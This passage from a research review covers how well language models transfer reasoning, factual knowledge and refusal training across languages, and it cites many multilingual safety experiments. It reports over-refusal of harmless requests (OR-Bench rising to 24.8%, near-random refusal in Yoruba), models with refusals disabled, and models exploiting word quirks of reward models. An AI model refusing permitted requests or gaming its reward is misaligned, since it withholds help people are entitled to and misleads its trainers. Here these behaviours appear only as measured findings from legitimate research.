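Comparisons between training languages can mislead, because a model trained on problems in one language may reason in another. Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on German problems produced better results across languages than training on English ones (71.5% against 62.7% on MGSM). But on MMath500, their German-trained model answered none of the German questions in German; its reasoning had drifted into English or a mixture of languages. In a larger study by Dobler and colleagues, where the runs being compared all rewarded English reasoning, training in German beat training in English by only one or two points in most other languages.

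To separate reading from reasoning, Yong and colleagues then forced the 14-billion-parameter s1 to reason in each of 11 languages, whatever the language of the question. They opened its reasoning with a sentence in the chosen language and added instructions to stay in that language. When both the question and the reasoning were in English, the model solved 94.4% of MGSM problems.

| Language | Question in this language, reasoning in English | Question in English, reasoning in this language | Both in this language |
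|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 89.6% | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| Thai | 89.2% | 94.8% | 86.4% |
| Bengali | 86.8% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Telugu | 60.0% | 84.0% | 54.4% |
| Swahili | 59.6% | 84.0% | 44.4% |

Asking the question in Swahili lowered the score by 34.8 points, while making the model reason in Swahili about an English question lowered it by 10.4. In both Swahili and Telugu, most of the loss came from reading the problem. Faulty translations can't explain much of that loss, at least in Swahili, because GPT-5 solved nearly all of the Swahili version even before the test was corrected. The forced reasoning may have contained some English, in which case the second column slightly understates the loss from reasoning in these languages.

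This fits a finding by Hu and colleagues, reported in the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), that reasoning that needs no outside knowledge transfers almost completely between languages, while recall of facts is much less reliable. It also means that a low Swahili maths score is weak evidence that reasoning skill has failed to generalize, because often the model didn't understand the problem well enough to reason about it.

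### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

When Yong and colleagues made s1 reason in the language of the question, its accuracy on MGSM fell by 0.7–2.4 points in high-resource languages, depending on the model's size, and by 7.4–9.2 points in the group of Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The high-resource group includes English, which makes its average loss slightly smaller.

Grade-school maths tests probably understate how much accuracy models lose when they reason in languages other than English. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six reasoning models in 11 languages, with problems that included AIME, a demanding American competition for school pupils. They started the model's reasoning with a translated sentence stating the language it would use. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, this raised the share of AIME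 reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% and cut accuracy from 26% to 17%. The accuracy of Skywork-OR1, another model of that size, fell from 44.8% to 29.6%. On MGSM, which uses grade-school problems, the DeepSeek model lost no accuracy. Weaker models tend to lose more. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, found that reasoning in English gave an average advantage of 5.4% for QwQ-32B and 26.8% for an eight-billion-parameter distilled Llama.

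All these experiments make a model reason in a language it has rarely used for reasoning, so the loss of accuracy might be partly due to a lack of training. A little training does not remove the loss. When Qi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, it kept to the language better but still lost accuracy. Training on more examples can even do harm. In *ReasonXL* (2026), supervised fine-tuning moved most of two models' reasoning into four target languages, but lowered accuracy on science questions by 4–11 points for one model and 25–34 for the other. A round of GRPO afterwards brought accuracy back to the starting level or above in half of the settings.

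Sustained reinforcement learning does better. Dobler and colleagues compared runs that rewarded reasoning in English with runs that rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language. In the languages they trained on, the English advantage averaged only 1.3–4.1 points, depending on the model, although it was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

Yang and colleagues found that even one extra training language can help. When they told their English-trained model to reply in the language of the question, it averaged 54.2% over 11 languages. Without that instruction it scored 57.8%, but 76% of its replies were in the wrong language. They then trained another copy on the same 1,000 problems in both English and Russian. This model scored 57.9% with the instruction and 58.4% without it, and almost always replied in the right language either way. Training in Russian seems to have taught the model to reason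 in non-English languages generally.

The benefit extended to languages not used in training. Swahili rose from 19.4% to 26.2%, and the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu rose from 29.5% to 36.3%. Some of this came from having more data, since doubling the English problems instead of adding a second language produced a little under half of the overall improvement. Using the same problems in both languages raised scores about one point more than using different ones. Adding six more languages, none of them Swahili, raised Swahili to 33.8%, while English fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. The first added language accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement outside English.

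*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models usually reason better in English, but sometimes mistranslate the question into English and then solve the wrong problem. Reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided some of those errors.

### How much is kept

The table below gives retention after training in English only. High-resource here means Spanish, French, German, Russian, Japanese and Chinese.

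| Study, model and test | Language of reasoning | High-resource | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, s1 14B, MGSM | English | 0.89–0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Same model and test | The question's | 0.87–0.99 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, MGSM | Mostly the question's | 0.71–0.90 | 0.55 | not tested | 0.11 |
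| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, MATH500 | The question's | 0.67–0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Low retention does not necessarily mean that the training failed to transfer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, retention in Swahili was already 0.24 before the English training, so the figure mostly reflects how little Swahili the model knew. Stronger models can retain far more, as GPT-5 did in Swahili, though outsiders don't know how much Swahili its training included.

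Small and mid-sized open models trained in English reach roughly 67–99% of their English score in high-resource languages and 11–92% in low-resource ones, where Bengali is near the top and Swahili is at the bottom. The share of the training gain that carries over varies less. In the study by Dobler and colleagues, which let the models reason in English, it was 79–88% in high-resource languages and 67–88% in low-resource ones.

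## How well factual knowledge carries over

A model can work out a sum from the numbers in the question, but it can only know who dubs Brad Pitt in German films if it has read the answer, probably in German. Models are much worse at giving that answer in another language, such as Korean, than at reasoning in that language.

### Facts that only one language covers

The Brad Pitt question comes from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. *ECLeKTic* takes 384 questions from these articles and translates each into the other 11 languages. Its transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language (the language of the article) that the model also answers correctly in the target language. This is a little stricter than retention, because a model gets no credit for questions it missed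 in the source language.

GPT-4o scored 67.0%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.8%, so roughly a third or more of the facts that the leading models of early 2025 could recall in one language did not carry over to another. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters scored between 17.2% and 40.3%. Greater size helped only up to a point. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a more than fivefold increase from 14 billion parameters added about seven points. The bigger models recalled more facts in the source language, but the share that carried over hardly rose.

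Script made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly answered in Indonesian every question it had answered correctly in German, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet. From Portuguese to Japanese, which use different scripts, the figure was only 23.5%. Figures for single language pairs are imprecise because only 16 questions came from German and 28 from Portuguese. The test also assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is rare in that language's training text. If the training text included some of the answers in several languages, true transfer is lower than these scores.

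Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five open reasoning models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on ECLeKTic and a similar test. The analysis controlled for the model, the source language and the model's score on a reading test in the language of the question, which supplies all the facts in a passage and so measures command of the language. With these controls, a correct answer was still 12–13 percentage points more likely when the source language and the language of the question shared a script, while belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. Some of the script effect may come from the questions themselves, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

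Models sometimes answer factual questions better in the original language than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, took factual multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests and machine-translated them into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.2% on the Chinese questions, from 78.1% to 67.6% on the Korean ones and from 83.8% to 77.5% on the Arabic ones. Faulty translations may explain part of this, and two of the four main models did better on the Arabic questions in English. In the maths experiments, by contrast, models did best when the question was in English. Factual recall seems to depend on the language in which the model read the facts, as well as on how well it knows the language of the question.

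### An experiment that controlled what the model read

Outsiders have to guess what text a released model was trained on in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this uncertainty by controlling the Persian training data. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had not been trained on Persian and continued its pretraining on about 55 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to preserve what it had already learned. Beforehand, they chose 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of them, which removed 8.5% of the Persian text. If the model could then correctly state in Persian where Einstein died, it had either learned this from English or guessed.

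Oji and colleagues offered five answers to each question and made guessing hard by choosing wrong answers that were close to the truth. For example, Berlin was one of the wrong answers for where Einstein died, which was Princeton. They put each candidate answer into five Persian sentences and counted the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Chance would give 20%. The original English model, which could not read Persian, got 26.0%, which they treat as the floor.

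The table shows accuracy in Persian, split by whether the same model answered the question correctly in English.

| Persian text used in training | Facts known in English | Facts not known in English |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original English model) | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Every sentence naming a subject deleted | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer deleted | 48.9% | 30.1% |
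| Random sentences deleted, facts left in | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Everything | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The second row is the main result. In Persian, the model scored 39.9% on facts it knew in English and 24.4% on facts it didn't. The lower score is slightly below the floor, so the model was guessing on those facts. The 15.5-point gap suggests that knowledge transferred, though a gap could also appear without transfer if some facts are easier to get right in both languages. In that case the original English model should show a similar gap, but its gap was only 3.4 points. This check isn't conclusive, because a model that can't read Persian also can't use hints in a Persian sentence that would help a reader guess.

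The 39.9% includes lucky guesses. If about 25% of guesses succeed, the model could really use about 20% of the facts it knew in English when asked in Persian, calculated as (39.9 − 25) / (100 − 25). This estimate is rough because some of the English answers were lucky too.

The remaining rows show how much the model gains from reading a fact directly. Deleting a similar amount of random text did no harm, so the loss in the second row came from the missing facts. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer was not enough to hide a fact, probably because neighbouring sentences still revealed it.

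The design is harsh in that the model never saw the Persian spelling of Einstein's name, which shares no letters with the English one. But when Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences that gave no facts about them, overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. It rose by 2.9 points when they posed the test as questions and answers, so unfamiliar names probably aren't the main cause. The model is also very small by current standards, and two languages with different scripts are a hard case.

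### Which facts get through

Facts carried over much more often when English text mentioned their subject frequently. The transfer rate was close to the minimum for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and 46–51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Facts about Persian culture transferred worst because English text contains so little about them. Of the facts it knew in English, the model got 25.0% of those about Persian culture right in Persian, compared with 41.5% of those about globally famous subjects.

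Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found a similar effect in OLMo 7B, a mainly English model with public training data. They tested copies saved at many points in its pretraining on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer.

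Liu and colleagues then looked at the exceptions, facts that the model got right in a language even though the names seldom appeared together in that language. Each language other than English had between 134 and 384 of these, and they attribute most of them to transfer from English. The exceptions clustered in relations whose answers are names from a short list, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Languages written in the Latin alphabet also gained on other relations, including citizenship, where the Catalan *Bulgària* and the Turkish *Bulgaristan* resemble the English name. Most of the transfer happened early in training. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model got over 60% of the exceptional facts right within the first 20,000 of 400,000 steps.

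This is weaker evidence of transfer than the Persian experiment. Answers from a short list are easy to guess. The cut-off for counting a fact as rare also ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so some of the "rare" facts were not very rare.

### Stored separately, or stored but not found?

A model that answers a question correctly in German but wrongly in Korean could be doing so for either of two reasons. It may have stored the fact in a form tied to German, which its Korean processing doesn't connect to. Or it may have stored the fact in a form that any language could use, but fail to retrieve it when the question is in Korean.

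Researchers test the first explanation with knowledge editing, which changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a chosen false answer about one fact. If all languages draw on a single copy of the fact, an edit made in English should also change the answer in Hindi. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that edits in seven-billion-parameter models spread mostly between languages with the same script. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with another script 36% of the time, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Giving the same answer in two languages is therefore poor evidence of a shared copy.

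Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. With one method, English edits took effect in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German and 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. (Taking effect only means that the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one.) Their explanation is geometric. An English edit adds a change r₁ to the model's activations when it reads the English question. When it reads the Hindi version, the edit adds only αr₁, where α depends on how closely the model's internal descriptions of the subject match in the two languages. If the Hindi answer requires a change r₂, the edit misses by

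r₂ − αr₁.

For German, α reached about 0.4, but for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08. Because r₂ pointed largely in a different direction from r₁, a larger α would not have closed the gap. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that edits in different languages barely overlap, and interprets this as evidence that the model stores facts separately for each language. Verma and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the layer an editing method changes may not be where the model stores the fact.

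Models can store the same fact separately in each language. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models from scratch on invented facts in two artificial languages. All the models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that transferred well had formed a shared internal representation of each fact early in training, while the others had formed a separate one for each language. Separate representations were more likely when the languages were easy to tell apart, for example because they used different scripts. They were also more likely when the language was a clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mentions more Spanish cities. When the researchers evened out this difference between the languages, transfer improved even when no fact was stated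 in both.

Evidence for the second explanation comes from getting more facts out of a model without training it further. Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from and gave it the article's title in that language, which raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 75.8%. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models consider where a fact came from and then choose a language to reason in. This added about 15 points on ECLeKTic, compared with 9 for reasoning in English and 6 for reasoning in the language of the question. Combining answers from several languages added as many as 21 points.

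Names are a large part of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the original spelling of names in otherwise translated questions, and Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. Bandarkar and colleagues ran a similar test, putting the original name at the start of the model's reasoning. This reduced the gap between same-script and cross-script questions from 6.6 points to 4.1 in the largest model.

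Piratla and colleagues also asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times per language. One question was when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers scattered around the right year, whereas guesses made with no knowledge of the organization could have fallen in almost any century. The researchers estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions follow this pattern of unsteady recall. Their criterion was loose because they compared averaged numerical summaries of the answers, which can be close even when the answers differ.

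The two explanations are compatible. A model can still recall a fact stored in a form tied to Hindi if it switches to Hindi, so recalling the fact this way shows that the model has stored it, but not whether the languages share one copy. Most likely, training often splits facts by language, especially across scripts, and large reasoning models partly work around the split. The small Persian model could not do so in its test, which compared the probabilities of finished sentences.

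### The choice of capability sets the bar

Whether capabilities carry over further than alignment depends on which capability we pick. In the study by Dobler and colleagues, 79–88% of the reasoning gain from English training carried over to high-resource languages. The best models in the ECLeKTic study could use 61–67% of their facts in another language, and the Persian model about 20%. These figures come from different measures and models, so they are only roughly comparable. But if 75% of a model's refusal of harmful requests carried over, refusal would probably carry over less well than reasoning and better than factual recall.

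Reasoning is a fairer comparison than factual recall for the dispute that Soares started, because his argument is about general problem-solving ability. Refusal is also more like a skill than a fact, since a model has to apply it to requests it has never seen. If refusal carried over better than facts about Persian poets, that would be weak evidence against his argument. Factual recall is more relevant where good conduct depends on particular knowledge, such as the local name of a drug, and in tests of honesty, where a model may answer falsely because it can't recall the fact in that language.

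Reasoning tests can also depend on factual knowledge. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small models play games against themselves, with each side using a different language. One game, Nim, has a known winning strategy, which two of the three models mentioned and played far less often in Arabic and Hebrew. Most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had switched to the Latin alphabet while reasoning. A low score in Hebrew could therefore mean that the model failed to recall a method it could have carried out. School arithmetic, or a puzzle that comes with its rules and method, is a cleaner measure of reasoning to compare with refusal.

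## Training a model to refuse in English and testing it in other languages

Dobler and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning gain from English training appeared in other languages. The equivalent test for refusal is to train a model to refuse harmful requests in English, then compare how many harmful answers it gives in other languages before and after that training. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran this test in 12 European languages and concluded that English training alone is not enough. Their figures support this conclusion for the larger of their two models, but not for the smaller one.

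### The RefusEU experiment

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, open models from Meta with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had already trained both to refuse, which would have left little for new training to improve. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore started from versions in which other developers had disabled the refusals. On average, these versions gave harmful answers to 59.4% (8B) and 67.9% (70B) of the test requests.

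The training data, RefusEU, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models wrote all of it, starting from a category of crime, a specific activity and a style such as slang or role play. The researchers then trained with DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer.

RefusEU covers six languages it classes as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six it classes as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), though even the second six have far more text online than Swahili or Yoruba. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm. Two safety classifiers labelled the replies, and GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where they disagreed.

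The table gives the harmful-answer rate after training on four sets of languages. "Other high" is the average for the five high-resource languages besides English, and "low" is the average for the six low-resource ones.

| Trained on | Pairs | 8B: English | 8B: other high | 8B: low | 70B: English | 70B: other high | 70B: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (refusals disabled) | 0 | 74.7% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
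| English only | 2,889 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Meta's released model | – | 0.6% | 2.3% | 18.5% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

English-only training cut the average over all 12 languages to 2.5% for the 8B model and 5.1% for the 70B model. No language stayed above 6.2% in the 8B model, but in the 70B model Slovak stayed at 13.5% and Slovenian at 19.8%.

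The starting rates differ a good deal between languages. The 8B model began with harmful answers to 74.7% of the English requests but only 26.2% of the German ones, so the German rate could never fall by as many points as the English one. This drags down the transfer ratio, which is only 0.76 for the 8B model in the low-resource languages, although few harmful answers remained there. A fairer measure in this case is the share of the harmful-answer rate that training removed:

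share removed = 1 − (rate after training / rate before training).

| Trained on | 8B: other high | 8B: low | 70B: other high | 70B: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 96.6% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 86.8% |
| Six high-resource languages | 94.8% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| All twelve | 98.2% | 89.9% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| All but English | 98.0% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 95.8% |

English-only training cut the rate in English by 98.7% in the 8B model and 99.9% in the 70B model. Nearly all of that reduction carried over to the other high-resource languages, and most of it to the low-resource ones. The 70B model's average reduction was 86.8%, ranging from 98% in Polish and 95% in Czech to 81% in Slovak and 73% in Slovenian.

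### Is English alone enough?

The researchers' conclusion holds for the 70B model. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to about 20% of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. Across the low-resource languages, its rate of harmful answers was almost 12 times as high after English-only training as after training on all twelve.

For the 8B model, training in English only did better on average than training in all twelve languages, at 2.5% against 3.5%. The researchers call the twelve-language mix the best for both model sizes, but in their table it has the worst average of the four for the 8B model. With 16,800 test requests, luck in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain a one-point gap. But the researchers report only one training run per setting, and a repeat might give a different result. On one outside test of toxic output,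 the English-only 8B model did better than the twelve-language one (1.0% against 2.2%), and on another they tied at 3.0%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other languages separately, always with 2,889 pairs. These runs are the fairest comparison in the study because the amount of data is equal. English was the best single language to train on. French came second, with an average harmful-answer rate of 3.5% over the 12 languages, and Latvian came last with 20.8%. In seven of the 11 other languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. For example, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Transfer from Latvian to English was poor, with the model still giving harmful answers to 35.0% of English requests after Latvian training.

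The researchers say that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Training in Spanish brought the Portuguese rate down to 1.9%, and training in Portuguese brought the Spanish rate down to 2.1%, but training in English produced lower rates in both languages. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, yet training in either one left the other's rate at 14–18%.

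Cleaner data may contribute to English's advantage, but it is probably not the main reason. A reviewer read 100 pairs per language in machine translation and found that 93 of the supposedly harmful English answers were dangerous, compared with 63 of the Latvian ones. But German, with only 57, was still the third-best language to train on, while Polish, with 96, was a middling one.

### Replies in the wrong language

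Refusal seemed to carry over better in the weaker 8B model than in the 70B model, which would be surprising. Part of the explanation may be that the 8B model often stopped replying in the user's language. Before the English-only training, it replied in the right language to 84% of requests in the low-resource languages. Afterwards it did so for about half, and for only 23% in Slovak. The 70B model replied in the right language almost every time.

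If the 8B model was falling back on English, it could use the refusals it had just learned in English, whereas the 70B model had to produce a refusal in Slovenian. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The 8B model trained on all twelve languages answered in the right language more often than the English-only one and also gave more harmful answers, which fits this explanation. But the version trained on every language except English also answered in the right language more often than the English-only one, and it gave the fewest harmful answers of all.

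A second possibility is that the 8B model became less useful in general. The researchers did not test how often it refused harmless requests, but they gave each model 50 short everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's average score for doing the task correctly fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training, and to 1.7 after training on all twelve languages. The 70B model's score fell from 4.2 to 3.5 and 3.3 respectively. These scores need some caution because one column of results for the high-resource languages is identical to a column in the paper's table of fluency scores, which looks like a copying error.

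A score of 1.1 is close to the minimum. The 8B model's low harmful-answer rate is weak evidence that it had learned when to refuse, whether it was refusing these tasks, answering them in English or answering them badly. The 70B model is a better test of transfer because it still replied in the right language and did most tasks reasonably well. English-only training cut its harmful-answer rate in low-resource languages by 87%.

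Refusal training had almost no effect on scores on Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice test of knowledge. Over 11 languages, including Chinese and Korean, the 8B model's average went from 52.35% to 52.36% after English-only training, and the 70B model's went from 72.97% to 72.88%. Training on all twelve languages lowered the average by about 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model. In Lithuanian, the 70B model's knowledge score stayed at about 61.3% while its harmful-answer rate stayed at 8.2%, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. However, Global MMLU does not cover Slovak or Slovenian, where the gap was largest, and a model can do well on a multiple-choice test but still fail to write a useful reply.

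### New refusals or old ones?

Meta had safety-trained both models, so the English pairs may have restored old refusals instead of teaching new ones. If Meta's training included Spanish or Portuguese examples, restored refusals in those languages could be mistaken for transfer from English. Restoring old refusals would also help explain why English worked so well as a training language, if most of the original safety training was in English.

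Revival of the original safety behaviour can't easily explain all of these results, though. As released by Meta, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 33.7% of the Slovenian requests (29.5% in another of the paper's tables). After English-only training, the rate was 2.1%, far lower than restoring the original behaviour would produce. The new training requests also closely resembled the test requests, which gave the retrained model an advantage over Meta's version. In the 70B model, English-only training did not fully restore the original level of safety in the low-resource languages. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests, compared with 4.4% for the released model.

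A cleaner test would start from a model that has only had pretraining. An earlier experiment did this for toxic language, though not for refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, researchers used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English pairs, each pairing a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. The models then continued toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and the researchers counted how often at least one continuation was toxic. For mGPT, a small multilingual text predictor, this rate fell on average from 46.8% to 3.9%. mGPT had no earlier assistant training to revive, so the English training itself must have had an effect in other languages.

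The drop was smaller in larger models, such as Llama 3 8B, where toxicity fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers attributed this to adjusting less than 2% of the parameters in those models, to save computing power. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Avoiding toxic words is a simpler task than refusing, because the model does not have to judge what a user wants. In 2024, the researchers contrasted their result with earlier studies, which had found that training to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly, even to Chinese.

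Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether the reward models used in preference training carry over to other languages. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in one language and used them to improve models that wrote summaries in another. In the simpler version, the model wrote several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. Across 30 language pairs, a judge model preferred these summaries to those from the unimproved model 58.8% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no improvement. For some pairs, human raters preferred them more than 70% of the time. English was most often the best language for training the reward model.

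Sometimes a reward model from another language even did better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks in its own language, such as favouring certain words, and that a model writing in that language learns to exploit them. Their evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in rewards when the languages matched and 63% when they did not. The models in this experiment had also already learned to summarize in the target language, so only the criteria for a good summary had to transfer.

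### When English training does not carry over

English-only refusal training had cut the 8B model's harmful-answer rate by 96% in Italian, a high-resource language, but Wu and Brandao (2026) obtained much less reliable results with Italian in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*. They tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families for safety and bias, and most did worse in Italian than in English. Supervised fine-tuning on English safety examples sometimes failed to help in Italian, and it made some models worse. Training on both languages was also unreliable and repeatedly did worse than other methods. Adding safety instructions to the prompt generally worked.

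The type of training may account for some of the difference. Krasnodębska and colleagues used preference pairs, while Wu and Brandao trained their models to imitate examples. Imitation also carried over less well in several of the maths experiments. The models and definitions of safety differ too, so this is only a guess.

The same safety training can carry over to other languages better in one model than in another, so a good result with English-only training in one model is a poor guide to how another will do. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training on high-resource languages alone left Gemma 2 9B with a harmful-answer rate of 1.2% on AdvBench-x, a multilingual set of harmful requests. The same approach left Qwen3 8B with a rate of 5.9% on that test and 23.4% on MultiJail. Adding data in other languages made the transfer more consistent.

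### More languages or just more data?

In the 70B model, adding the other 11 languages to the training cut the harmful-answer rate in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 0.8%, but it also multiplied the number of training pairs by 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not train a model on the same number of English pairs (34,668), so they can't fully separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

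Their other runs suggest that the choice of languages mattered, as well as the amount of data. Training the 70B model on refusals in six high-resource languages instead of English alone gave it six times as much data and lowered the rate in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding refusals in the six low-resource test languages only doubled the data but brought the largest relative improvement, from 5.2% to 0.8%.

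*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* avoids this problem because its main comparison keeps the total at 50,000 prompts. The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, an assistant with no earlier preference training, on preferences in either English alone or five languages. They tested the general quality of its answers, not refusal. A judge model compared each trained version with the original, and the table shows the trained version's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

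| Training | English | Languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| DPO, five languages | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, English only | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, five languages | 25.0 | 19.4 |

With reinforcement learning, training in five languages instead of English alone more than doubled the gain in languages the model had not trained on. The gain in English grew by about the same factor, even though the model trained on only a fifth as many English prompts. In both cases, the gain in the untrained languages was about 0.8 of the English gain. Adding languages therefore seems to have improved the training overall without raising the share of the gain that carried over. The English figures come from only 200 test prompts, so they could be off by several points.

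With DPO, hardly any of the English gain carried over, whereas Krasnodębska and colleagues also used DPO and found that most of their gain did. A likely reason for the difference is that a refusal is much the same in every language, while writing a better answer in Turkish takes some skill in Turkish. If so, refusal is unusually easy to transfer, and its success is weaker evidence that other alignment behaviours will carry over too.

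Training on many languages can also help languages outside the training set. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a training set of harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful words in English prompts with blanks, translated the rest and filled in the blanks in each language, sometimes with local groups or events. This gave each language pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that otherwise share their wording. They first trained models to imitate suitable answers to both kinds of prompt, then trained them with DPO.

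On a test in 60 languages, this cut the average harmful-answer rate of Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B from 15.9% to 2.0%. Languages absent from the training set improved nearly as much as those in it. The model's refusal rate on closely matched harmless prompts rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything that sounded alarming.

On OR-Bench, another test of how often a model refuses harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although Neuwinger and colleagues judged that about 20% of those prompts were harmful. Capabilities also fell more than in the RefusEU experiment. The model's score dropped from 72.0% to 63.6% on MMLU, the original English version of Global MMLU, and from 84.0% to 68.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers suspect that these losses came from the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in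 and from how heavily the imitation stage altered the model.

Good example answers in low-resource languages are expensive to collect. Bu et al. (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, present a method that needs none, though it does need the same prompts in several languages. They report that it improved safety across languages with little effect on the models' general usefulness.

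## Why models refuse less in low-resource languages

The RefusEU experiment covered only European languages. In languages with much less text online, such as Sinhala and Yoruba, released models refuse far less often. Aziz and colleagues measured the gap in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models refused.

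| Model | Ten high-resource languages | Seven medium-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models seldom refused harmless requests in the low-resource languages other than Yoruba. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, which is close to refusing at random.

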